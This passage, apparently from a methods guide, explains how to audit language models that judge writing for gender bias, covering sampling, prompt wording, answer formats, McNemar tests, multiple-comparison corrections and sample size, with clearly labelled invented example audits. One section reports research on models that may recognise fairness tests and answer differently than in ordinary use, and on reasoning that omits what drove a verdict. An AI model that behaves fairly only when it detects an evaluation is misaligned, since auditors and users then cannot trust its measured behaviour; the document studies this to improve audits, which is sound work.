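Base rates may also differ between women and men in real samples. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge from interview transcripts whether people were depressed. According to a standard questionnaire, 23 of the 85 women and 19 of the 101 men were depressed, so a perfect model would have answered yes for women about 8 percentage points more often than for men. When its prompt included one example, GPT-4o-mini detected 81% of the depressed women and 74% of the depressed men. This difference in detection would widen the gap produced by the base rates alone.

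For a smaller trained model, Junias and colleagues removed the difference in base rates by drawing 19 people from each combination of gender and diagnosis. This makes error rates easier to compare but leaves out 110 of the 186 people in each draw. The yes-rates also no longer describe the original group, because half the people in the sample are depressed, compared with far fewer than half in the original group.

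### How to know who wrote a text

The best evidence of an author's gender is the author's own statement, as on TalkLife. When researchers have only names, they often use software that estimates gender from them. Lerchenmueller and colleagues could assign a likely gender to the first and last authors on over 90% of their articles. Stavrova and colleagues could classify only 48,241 first authors from 136,615 papers, mainly because many records gave initials instead of first names. They checked 200 of the classified names, and only three results differed from the software's. The check didn't cover names the software couldn't classify, and leaving those authors out can skew a sample if the software handles names from some countries worse than names from others.

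Inferring an author's gender from clues in the text is riskier. Herring and Paolillo identified bloggers' gender from names, direct statements and words such as "boyfriend", and kept only the unambiguous cases. This method favours people who write about their private lives. If the clues stay in the text, the judge model can also use them, and the gap between its judgments of women's and men's writing will combine the effect of the writing with the effect of knowing the author's gender.

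An auditor can check for such clues by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess the author's gender. When Yang and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer, GPT-4o guessed for only 4% to 13% of the essays, depending on the topic, and about 86% to 96% of those guesses were correct. Most of the essays evidently had few obvious clues. Results for texts where the model identifies the author's gender are worth reporting separately, since those texts may account for much of any gap between women's and men's results.

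### Which texts to include

If one woman wrote 50 of the 200 women's emails, a quarter of the women's yes-rate depends on her habits. The auditor can draw one text at random from each author, as Rosenblatt and colleagues did for their statistical models, or average the verdicts on each author's texts before comparing groups. Several texts by the same author do make it easier to separate the effect of genre from personal style. Herring and Paolillo, for example, favoured blogs with both diary and filter entries.

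The sample should include borderline texts as well as clear ones, because a small bias rarely changes the judgment of a clear case. Readers who don't know who wrote the texts can sort them into clear yes, clear no and borderline, and the auditor can then draw equal numbers by women and men from each category. The judge model shouldn't do the sorting, since any bias it has would shape the sample. Drawing extra borderline texts changes the overall yes-rates, so an auditor who wants to estimate the gender gap in everyday use must weight the categories back to their original proportions.

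Synthetic texts are easy to produce but can't replace real ones. A model told to write an email "as a woman" will reproduce a stereotype of how women write, and the audit will then measure the judge's reaction to that stereotype. Real texts may also be partly synthetic if the writers used a chatbot. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers' guesses of an author's gender shifted towards "male" after language models had rewritten the texts. The shift was small, but it makes texts edited by a model an unreliable sample of how women and men write on their own.

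Texts written before chatbots became common avoid the problem of AI-assisted writing, but they are more likely to be in a model's training data. A model that has seen a text along with its human rating may reproduce that rating, and so appear more accurate than it would be on new writing. The essays in Yang and colleagues' study came from a public dataset that had already been used in an online competition, whereas TalkLife's posts are available only under licence. Recent private texts are safest if their writers confirm that they wrote them unaided. An auditor who can't get enough of these can test older and newer texts separately to see whether the gender gap changes.

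### Why a few hand-picked examples mislead

Someone who suspects that a model is biased against women's emails may unintentionally test it with ten emails by women and ten by men that fit the suspicion. Choosing at random from a defined collection, such as all the emails a team sent in March, prevents this. Ten texts per group are still too few, because even if a judge model answers yes to 60% of all texts by each group, its yes rates on two random samples of ten will differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time.

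Running the same texts again doesn't make up for having too few writers, because it shows only how consistently the model judges those people, not how it would judge others. Junias and colleagues had only 19 depressed men, so each one accounts for more than five percentage points of the men's detection rate, and the seven-point difference between women and men amounts to one or two people. They averaged the results of 20 trials and reported the difference as statistically significant. With 42 depressed people in total, the difference could only have reached significance if the test treated repeated trials as new evidence.

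In a very large sample, by contrast, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. *Who Writes What* (2025) compared how well detectors of machine-written text worked on writing by women and by men. One detector's average score was 0.8000 for women and 0.7885 for men, a difference of about 0.01 with a p-value of practically zero, while several other detectors did slightly better on men's texts. A larger sample also doesn't correct an imbalance. The judge model in the genre example would still have a gap of −16 points if the sample grew from 400 texts to two million with the same mix of emails and forum posts.

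## Experiments that vary the audit: wording, answer format and models that recognise a test

Two auditors could give the same judge model the same 400 emails with the same author cues, ask about the same quality in different words, and measure different gender gaps. Several research teams have therefore kept the model and texts the same and changed only how they asked, to find out how much of a measured gap comes from the audit itself.

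### One question, many prompts

Even a question as short as "Is this text professional?" leaves at least five choices open:

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Is this text professional?" | "A text is professional if its wording and tone suit the work situation. Is this text professional?" |
| Direction | "Is this text professional?" | "Is this text unprofessional?" |
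| Author cue | "The writer is a woman", before the question | A woman's name at the end of the email |
| Answers allowed | Yes or no | Yes, no or unclear |
| Qualities per prompt | Professionalism only | Professionalism, politeness, empathy, self-praise and stereotypes together |

If the prompt doesn't define "professional", the judge model applies whatever it has learned about the word, including any association with men. A definition leaves less room for this, but the result may not hold for people who ask the question without one. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary users get should copy the prompts those users write.

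Asking about all five qualities at once takes fewer prompts, but the answers then depend on one another because the model writes them in order and each answer becomes part of the text it continues. A yes on professionalism may therefore make a yes on politeness more likely. The model may also recognise the prompt as a test of bias if the list includes stereotypes.

When a model can answer "unclear", the measured gap can depend on whether the auditor counts those answers. Suppose a model judges 100 emails under both labels. Under "woman" it gives 60 yeses, 20 noes and 20 unclears, and under "man" it gives 60 yeses, 35 noes and 5 unclears. The yes-rate is 60% under each label, so the gap is zero. An auditor who drops the unclear answers will calculate 60 out of 80 for "woman" (75%) and 60 out of 95 for "man" (63%), and report a gap of +12 points. The full counts are needed to see that the label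 changed how often the model gave a definite answer.

### Why yes/no questions get more negative answers

Models tend to judge more negatively when they have only two possible answers than when they can use a scale. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested this in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They first used 210 statements about values, for example on whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers were on the supporting side. When the models had to answer yes or no, support fell to 60.7%. Support was also lower than on the scale when the models answered with 1 or 0 instead of words, so the word "no" can't be the whole explanation.

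Their second experiment, with 213 news headlines, separated the effect of having two options from the effect of the words:

| How the model had to answer | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| A scale from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| The letter K or L, each meaning "positive" half the time | 24.6% |
| Yes or no to whether the headline is positive | 23.2% |
| Yes or no to whether the headline is negative | 59.3% |

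The letters have no meaning of their own here, so the fall from 39.9% to 24.6% comes from the two-way choice. Reversing the question then more than doubled the share of positive headlines, because a "no" now counted as positive. If models judge writing in the same way, "Is this text professional?" and "Is this text unprofessional?" could produce very different results for the same emails. The models in this study are now old, and they answered as survey respondents with assigned profiles. But the profiles were the same in every format, so they don't explain the differences.

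Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar shift in questions about English legal texts. When GPT-4o had to choose between two named options, it picked the second 37% of the time. When Braun turned the first option into a yes/no question, GPT-4o answered no 63% of the time. The other four models also shifted toward no, but there was no consistent pattern for German and Polish questions.

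The counts do not fit well with Braun's conclusion that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means. In questions that began "Do you disagree", answering "no" meant choosing the first option. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" only 1,476 times. All five models showed a drop. This looks more like a lean against the first option than towards "no". The neutral version also always listed that option first, which may have led models to choose it more often there.

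A negative lean that is equally strong for women and men can change the size of the gap, even though it is not gender bias. Suppose the label "woman" always cuts the odds of a yes by a third. If an email has a 50% chance of a yes under "man", its chance under "woman" is 40%, a gap of −10 points. If a stricter wording lowers the chance under "man" to 10%, the chance under "woman" falls to about 7%, and the gap is only −3 points. The audit is then much less likely to detect the label's effect, even though the effect on the odds is the same.

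Asking separately whether a text is "professional" and whether it is "unprofessional" helps to distinguish a change in the model's judgment of the text from other effects of a label. The judgment has changed if adding the label makes the model say "yes" less often to the first question and more often to the second. If the model says "no" more often to both, the label has changed something else, perhaps the model's general tendency to say "yes".

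Some prompts also tell the model to be fair. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, found that such an instruction usually reduced demographic differences in salary estimates. For prompts in English, it lowered the bias score of the model Sarvam 105B from 46.8 to 34.9 but raised that of GLM 5.1.

An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is closer to judging writing, although the authors were machines. Coding agents graded texts that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to texts labelled as the work of a more capable model. An instruction to rate fairly removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An audit that includes a fairness instruction is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves without one.

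### How much a different prompt can change the conclusion

Changes unrelated to a question's content can alter a bias score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a widely used test of social stereotypes. They formatted the answer options in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullet points, and asked for the answer either before or after the explanation. This made 22 versions of each prompt, each run five times.

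For a typical model and type of bias, the version of the prompt accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on questions with enough information to answer, and 61% on questions without it. Even if the version made no difference, it would appear to account for about 19%, because 22 groups of five scores would differ somewhat by chance. The percentages compare the effect of the version only with the variation from rerunning the same prompt, so they can be high even when the score changes little.

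The size of GLM 4.7 Flash's gender bias score ranged from 0.091 to 0.224 across answer formats, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. An auditor could therefore have reported more than twice as much gender bias by changing only the format. Tang and colleagues also report that some biases changed direction. In the reversals they list for this model, however, one of the two scores is always within 0.005 of zero, so the contrast is between some bias and almost none.

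The choice of model and prompt can also change the result of a comparison between groups. In 2025, researchers repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, two of them about politeness. They used 18 models and at least five prompts per task, then tested 2,361 differences between groups of texts, such as texts by male and by female authors. About 31% of the time, the best models' labels led to a different conclusion from human labels of the same texts about whether there was a significant difference, or in which direction. The smallest models' labels did so about half the time.

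Deliberately selecting the model and prompt made false positives more likely. In 94.4% of the comparisons where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. That figure partly reflects the number of combinations tried. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false positive 99% of the time.

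The 31% error rate is more worrying for an honest auditor because it doesn't depend on anyone picking a convenient result. Some of these errors occurred close to the significance threshold, where a few changed labels can change the result, but errors were also common far from it. High overall accuracy did not reliably prevent them, because the remaining labelling errors can be unequal between groups.

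An auditor can guard against this by choosing several wordings in advance and reporting the gap for each, instead of using a single template as most of GenderBench's tests do.

### Telling the model who wrote the text, or whom to imitate

Prompts that mention a woman can test different things. "A woman wrote this email. Is it professional?" gives the model information about the author, while "You are a woman. Is this email professional?" asks it to answer as a female reader. If the second prompt changes the answer, the change reflects the model's prediction of how women would judge the email and is not evidence that it treats women's writing differently. Some prompts are ambiguous, such as "I'm a woman. Is this email professional?", where the speaker could be the email's author or its recipient.

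Much of the research on gender and text judgments uses the imitation design. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the politeness of the POPQUORN emails. One type of prompt gave the model a gender, race, age, occupation and education. A second gave it placebo cues, such as a height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. A third gave no personal details.

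Adding demographic details to the prompt moved politeness ratings by an average of 0.17 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the stated gender. Some of the shifts from placebo details, such as a house number or zodiac sign, were even larger, especially when the models rated how offensive a text was. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographic details have a more systematic effect, because changing the specific house number or zodiac sign made no notable difference.

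Schäfer and colleagues' evidence on gender is thin, though. GPT-4o's ratings moved by 0.26 points when the prompt said "male" and by 0.24 when it said "female", but the same prompts also specified four other characteristics. The figures give only the size of each change, so they don't show whether "female" led to higher or lower ratings. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so the results don't show how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run again (the noise floor).

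An audit of author labels can use the same idea. Suppose 4% of verdicts change when the auditor repeats the prompt, 7% change when the writer's house number changes, and 9% change when the writer's gender changes. An auditor who reported only the 9% would overstate the role of gender, since changing any detail about the writer seems to change about 7% of verdicts. The auditor still needs to check the direction of the changes, because totals can hide a consistent lean, as they did for DeepSeek in the audit of emergency patients.

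### Scores, choices and rankings

The response format is the kind of answer the auditor requests: yes or no, a score, a ranking, or a choice between two texts. The best comparison of formats for gender bias is Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), which tested 22 models, most of them now old. Each model received 700 job descriptions, each with two CVs, one under a woman's name and one under a man's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again.

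The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. But when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference.

Rozado argues that direct comparison reveals biases that do not appear when each item is scored separately. Direct comparison also magnifies slight preferences, as in GenderBench's relationship conflicts. A yes/no question about one text is more like a separate score, so the 56.9% is a poor predictor of the gap that an audit of writing would find.

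Another problem with forced choices is that order can matter more than gender. Rozado's models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time. If the preferences for women and for the first CV simply add up, the models would choose a woman about 70% of the time when her CV came first and about 43% when it came second, so an auditor who always listed the woman second would conclude that the models favoured men.

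Whether the prompt allows ties can matter just as much. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés that differed only in a section on community work and interests, which suggested one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, or none. The results therefore concern ethnicity and don't directly measure gender bias. When the models had to pick one of two résumés, they usually picked the first. The apparent selection ratio relative to Anglo candidates (one group's selection rate divided by theirs) was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

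A model may choose a tie whenever its preference is weak, so a tie doesn't prove that it has no preference. But other results suggest that the forced choice created most of the disparity. A section that suggested no particular background beat the sections for all five backgrounds, including the Anglo one. When the models scored résumés separately, any general difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao also asked for yes/no shortlisting decisions, but most models shortlisted everyone, which left no differences to measure.

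Format may reverse the direction of a bias. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, had 14 models assess appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time, they slightly favoured people with Black, Hispanic or Asian names over people with white names. When they ranked several appeals together, they put people with Asian names slightly below people with white names. Ratings for women and men did not differ detectably.

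Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no when asked whether to shortlist, approve or escalate them, or ranked them four at a time. Only the names indicated race and gender.

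Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four groups (three racial or ethnic groups, and women). None of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the difference that Lukk found. In a rerun of Lukk's own appeals with the five models, both differences were in the direction that Lukk reported, but neither was significant.

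The paper's main results concern race. For gender, its appendix reports only whether women did better in ratings than in rankings. The differences were +0.03 standard deviations in hiring, +0.01 in lending and −0.01 in medicine, and none was distinguishable from zero. These figures compare formats, so they don't measure the gap between women and men in any one format. The 36 comparisons did include yes/no comparisons of women and men, none of which was significant.

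Of these experiments, the yes/no decisions come closest to an audit of writing. The models shortlisted 56% of job applications, and the difference in rate between Black and white names was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2). This may be weaker evidence against bias than the narrow interval suggests, because each field had only 12 basic applications, and few of them may have been borderline.

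Position again mattered about as much as any demographic trait of the applicant. Being listed first of four raised an application by 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more than demographics.

In a test of reworded prompts, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names, but the difference came from a mistake in the design. The schedule had accidentally matched Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those matched with white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Samples of real writing have a similar imbalance between emails and forum posts, but this experiment was meant to prevent one.

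Once they corrected this, rewording made no detectable difference. They used only two paraphrases of a rating instruction, a much narrower test than the 22 formats Tang and colleagues tried, so the two results don't conflict.

### When a model recognises a fairness test

A model could treat women and men alike in an obvious test but differently in ordinary use. Its training may have included published bias tests and discussion of the right answers.

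*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested for this effect in the pronouns six models chose for people with traits such as a moustache or long hair. Prompts that mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, as bias tests often do, led the models to use "they" more and "he" less. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two earlier tests, the bias scores changed and sometimes reversed. The effects also looked larger in the words the models chose than in the probabilities they assigned to words. A yes/no verdict can exaggerate a small shift in the same way.

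Some of these changes altered the task as well as hinting at a test. One prompt asked for the first "word" that came to mind, while another asked for the first "gendered pronoun". Gao and Kreiss also caution that their results don't require models to be aware of being tested. Models may simply have learned that texts resembling bias tests contain "they" more often.

Lukk's study compares obvious and disguised tests more directly. The models divided $10,000 among several appeals. When the appeals differed only in the applicants' gender, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between women and men was $25. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison harder to spot, the typical model split the money equally 28% of the time, and the average gap was $102.

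Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious version as a test, but also that equal shares may be the right answer to equal need. The larger gap in the disguised version isn't clear evidence of hidden bias either. It averages the size of each model's gap, regardless of direction, so random variation can only increase it, and there is far more variation when the appeals differ. A placebo version, with disguised appeals from people of the same gender, would have indicated how large a gap to expect by chance.

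Vohra and Ravikiran included such a control in their rankings. They also showed the models the requests again in new conversations and asked what they were for, either with a list of possible answers or as an open question:

| What differed among the four applications | Rankings with all four tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness or bias test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
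| Only the race suggested by the name | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Quality and race | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models judged otherwise identical applications equal whether the added detail was race or a hobby. This weakens Lukk's argument that equal treatment is specific to race and gender. Lukk had noted that the models rarely split the money equally when the appeals gave different causes of hardship, but a cause of hardship, unlike a hobby, is a possible reason to give someone more or less.

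The last two columns show that the estimate of recognition depends heavily on how the auditor asks. When choosing from a list of answers, the models labelled 74% of requests that contained no demographic comparison as fairness tests, but they almost never did so when answering in their own words.

When asked the open question after seeing only a single application, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test in 0% of cases. This is encouraging for audits that present one text at a time, but these applications used only names, and a stated label may make the test easier to recognise.

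A model may recognise a test without changing its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and a finding that models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. A model's explanation of its verdict also can't establish what influenced it. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which models in realistic hiring tests favoured women and Black candidates without mentioning this in their reasoning.

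If a judge model recognises an audit and adjusts its answers, a gap of zero may not hold outside audits. A gap that appears in an obvious test still shows that the label can change verdicts, but its direction may be misleading. A model that has learned to avoid seeming biased against women might say yes to women more often than to men in a test, but equally often or less often in everyday use.

An auditor can disguise an audit of writing by putting the gender cue where it would normally appear, such as in an email's signature, and asking what a user might ask, such as "Does this sound professional enough for a client?" Gao and Kreiss also suggest adding unrelated filler questions, which help only when one conversation contains several texts.

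An auditor can run the same emails in an obvious and a disguised version and compare the gender gap in the answers. The disguise often weakens the gender cue too, since a signature is easier to overlook than "The writer is a woman". A smaller gap in the disguised version may therefore mean that the model overlooked the name. If the gap grows or changes direction, a weaker cue is a less likely explanation, and it becomes more plausible that the model recognised the obvious version as a test.

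### Planted differences

An audit that finds no gap is informative only if it could have found one. To check this, an auditor can plant a difference of known size in the results and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical rankings:

| Planted difference | Recovered difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
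| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger differences but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest ranking difference in Lukk's study was 0.067 places, so these medical rankings could easily have missed a bias of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran later collected more hiring rankings and could then rule out a penalty that large for Black names in hiring, but not in lending or medicine.

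The method is easy to apply to yes/no verdicts. With 200 emails judged under both labels, an auditor can copy the results and change ten randomly chosen yeses under "woman" to noes, which lowers the yes rate for that label by exactly five points. The auditor can repeat this with many random selections and count how often the difference between the labels is statistically significant. If it rarely is, the original finding of no gap can't rule out a five-point bias.

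Planted verdicts bypass the judge model, so they test only the sample size and the analysis. To check whether the model overlooked the writer's name, the auditor can ask it in a separate conversation who wrote the email and whether the name suggests a woman or a man. The auditor can also check that the audit's yes/no question works at all by including a few pairs in which the text itself differs, such as a polite email with and without an added insult. If the judge model calls both versions professional, its identical verdicts for women and men are no evidence of fairness.

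## Reporting yes-rates by group and reading small gaps

Suppose an auditor collects 400 work emails, each by a different writer, and asks a judge model whether each one is professional. The model sees every email twice, in separate conversations, once with "The writer is a woman" and once with "The writer is a man". The audit and its results are invented:

| | Yes as a man's | No as a man's | Total |
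|---|---|---|---|
| Yes as a woman's | 240 | 8 | 248 |
| No as a woman's | 20 | 132 | 152 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The yes-rate is 248 out of 400 (62%) under "woman" and 260 out of 400 (65%) under "man", so the gap is −3 percentage points. The whole gap comes from the 28 discordant pairs, which are 7% of the emails. A report should print all four counts so that readers can check every calculation below, which they can't do from the gap alone.

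### Is the gap more than chance?

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no answers, uses only the discordant pairs. If the label has no effect on the chance of a yes, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 28 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8, in either direction:

*p = 2 × P(8 or fewer heads in 28 tosses) ≈ 0.036*

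This is the exact version of the test. A common approximation gives 0.023 for the same counts, which is too low with so few discordant pairs, so a report should name the version used.

To judge the size of the gap, the auditor needs an interval, which starts from the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from one sample of emails to another. With *b* for the emails that got a yes only as a woman's, *c* for those that got a yes only as a man's, and *n* for all the emails:

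*standard error = √[(b + c) − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(28 − 144/400) / 400 ≈ 0.013*

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about −5.6 to −0.4 points. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new emails from the same source, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. The data are compatible with gaps ranging from almost zero to nearly twice the measured size.

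An auditor who overlooked the pairing might treat the verdicts as two separate samples of 400 emails:

*standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 400) ≈ 0.034*

The interval would then run from about −9.7 to +3.7, and the auditor would find no clear gap. This calculation allows for one group having better emails by chance, which is impossible when both groups have the same emails. The wider interval is right when an audit compares 400 real texts by women with 400 different texts by men, because one set could happen to be better written.

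The same result can sound mild or alarming depending on which ratio the auditor reports. The ratio of the yes-rates is 0.62 / 0.65, or 0.95, so "woman" gets about 5% fewer yeses than "man". But among the discordant pairs, the verdict went against "woman" 2.5 times as often as against "man". This second ratio has a wide 95% interval, roughly 1.1 to 5.7, because it depends on only 28 emails. Young and Matthews used a similar ratio in their audit of emergency patients. Their estimate for DeepSeek was 2.15, with a narrower interval of 1.90 to 2.44 because more than 1,000 pairs were discordant.

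### Testing five qualities at once

Suppose the auditor also asked whether each email was polite, empathetic, boastful and stereotyped, and only professionalism had a p-value below 0.05. This result is less surprising with five tests than with one. If no label had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 5, or 0.01, so the p-value of 0.036 is not significant. The matching 99% interval runs from −6.4 to +0.4 and includes zero. Adding a third label, such as "The writer is non-binary", would mean three comparisons for each quality, or 15 tests, and lower the threshold to about 0.003.

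The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when the tests overlap, such as when one model judges the same emails for professionalism and politeness. Vohra and Ravikiran corrected their 36 comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. This method is more lenient when many results are strong, so in the invented audit, a p-value of 0.036 could pass only if at least three of the other four qualities also had p-values below 0.05.

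Failing a correction doesn't show that the gap is zero. Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar result for race. Ratings slightly favoured job applicants with Black names, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092 points, and the difference appeared in four of the five models. It failed the correction, but they acknowledge that a reader could see it as a small, consistent advantage, and they describe it as below the threshold rather than as zero. The invented result should be described the same way.

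The correction must cover every test the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. An auditor who tested five qualities and published only professionalism would seem to have a significant result. The auditor can test professionalism alone at 0.05 and treat the other four qualities as exploratory only if a dated plan shows that professionalism was the main question from the start.

### Refusals, repeated runs and repeated authors

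The invented judge model answered every prompt, but real ones sometimes refuse or give an unusable answer. Most of the tests in GenderBench report how many prompts got no valid answer, which Pikuliak includes to help identify models that can't follow the instructions. A gender audit should report that number separately for each label. If the invented model had refused to judge six of the emails under "woman", counting those refusals as yeses instead of noes would move the gap by 1.5 points, half its size. Reporting the gap both ways lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the refusals.

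The report should also give the noise floor, which is the share of verdicts that change when the auditor reruns the same prompts. If the auditor reruns all 400 "man" prompts and 16 verdicts change, the noise floor is 4%. Most of the 28 discordant pairs could then be noise, so the auditor can't claim that gender decided the verdict on 7% of the emails.

Noise is a smaller threat to the gap itself because, if the label has no effect, random changes are equally likely in each direction, and McNemar's test already allows for that. But it makes a single run less dependable. A second run of the invented audit might give ten yeses only under "woman" and 17 only under "man", for a gap of −1.75 points and a p-value of 0.25. The problem remains even when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, is set to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used that setting but warn that it doesn't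 guarantee identical answers, and that their tests for small differences don't account for variation between runs.

A better method is to run each prompt several times, then for each email subtract the share of yeses under "man" from the share under "woman". The average of these 400 differences is the gap, and their standard deviation divided by √400 is its standard error. The sample size is still 400 emails. If five runs gave identical answers and the auditor counted them as 2,000 pairs, McNemar's p-value would fall from 0.036 to less than one in a million without any new information.

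Several emails by one author cause a similar problem. A writer who always softens requests may have several borderline emails, so their verdicts tend to change together. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, by a design effect:

*design effect = 1 + (emails per author − 1) × correlation*

This correlation measures how similar the woman-minus-man differences are across emails by the same author. If 100 people had written four emails each and the correlation was 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9. The 400 emails would then provide about as much information as 210 emails by different people, and the interval would widen to about −6.6 to +0.6, which includes zero.

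An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can use a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the gap each time. If the data has several emails per author, each draw should select authors and keep all their emails together. GenderBench calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, but Pikuliak warns that the method doesn't suit some measures, such as a maximum. That is a reason to be careful with scores like the one in his test of stress judgments, which subtracts the lowest of three yes-rates from the highest. A separate interval for each pair of labels would be easier to trust.

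### Results for each wording and each model

Suppose the auditor had planned three wordings of the question and ran the same 400 emails with each. These results are also invented:

| Question | Yes only as a woman's | Yes only as a man's | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this text professional?" | 8 | 20 | −3.0 | 0.036 |
| The same, with a definition of "professional" | 9 | 15 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
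| "Does this sound professional enough for a client?" | 7 | 17 | −2.5 | 0.06 |

The three gaps are in the same direction and differ by at most 1.5 points, which is well within their uncertainty, so they don't show that the model is biased with the first wording and fair with the others. To decide whether a definition reduces the gap, the auditor would have to test the difference between the first two gaps directly. To summarise all three, the auditor can average each email's woman-minus-man differences across the wordings and calculate one interval from the 400 averages. Adding up the discordant pairs from all three tests would be a mistake, because the same borderline emails probably appear among them several times.

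Each model also needs its own row. An average over five models can hide one with a large gap, or two with gaps in opposite directions. It also describes only those five models. Agreement between models is weaker confirmation than it seems. Pikuliak found that 12 models from different developers had very similar patterns of bias. He attributes this to similar training methods and to developers sometimes training on their competitors' outputs.

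The same ratio can be statistically significant for one model but not for another. In Young and Matthews' audit, Nemotron and Mistral both had a ratio of 0.92, a slight lean against men. Young and Matthews describe Nemotron's lean as small but statistically detectable, with an interval of 0.87 to 0.98, and Mistral's as near parity. Nemotron changed its answer on more than three times as many pairs as Mistral did, so there was more evidence about the direction of its changes, but its lean was no larger.

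### How many texts a small gap requires

Before collecting emails, the auditor should work out how many are necessary. Power is the probability that an audit will find a gap of a given size if it exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. For counterfactual pairs, with *d* for the expected share of discordant pairs and *g* for the true gap, both as fractions, the number of texts is approximately:

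*n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²*

The 7.85 comes from the usual choices of 80% power and a threshold of 0.05. The table uses the discordance in the invented audit, 7%, and compares the result with separate samples of real writing in which the yes-rates are around 63%:

| True gap | Emails judged under both labels | Real emails needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 600 | 4,000 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 9,100 |
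| 1 point | 5,500 | 36,000 |

With 400 emails, the invented audit had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01, the auditor would need about 2,000 emails to detect a gap of 2 points and 8,200 to detect a gap of 1. Testing an unstable model takes even more emails. If 20% of pairs were discordant, mostly from noise, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 3,900 emails at the ordinary threshold. Averaging several runs per prompt would reduce that number.

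A small audit that finds a significant gap will probably overestimate it. With 28 discordant pairs, a split of 19 to 9 isn't significant (p = 0.09) but 20 to 8 is, so the smallest significant gap in 400 emails is 3 points. If the true gap were 1 point, any significant result would overstate it at least threefold.

Yes-rates near 0% or 100% are a separate problem, because they leave few verdicts that can change. Suppose the judge model answers yes to 395 of the 400 emails under "man". Even if it answered yes to all 400 under "woman", there would be only five discordant pairs and the p-value would be 0.0625, so no preference for women, however strong, could produce a significant result. An audit needs at least six discordant pairs to reach 0.05, and eight to reach 0.01, even if they all go in the same direction. Adding more emails of the same kind helps only slowly, so it is usually better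 to add borderline emails or ask a stricter question.

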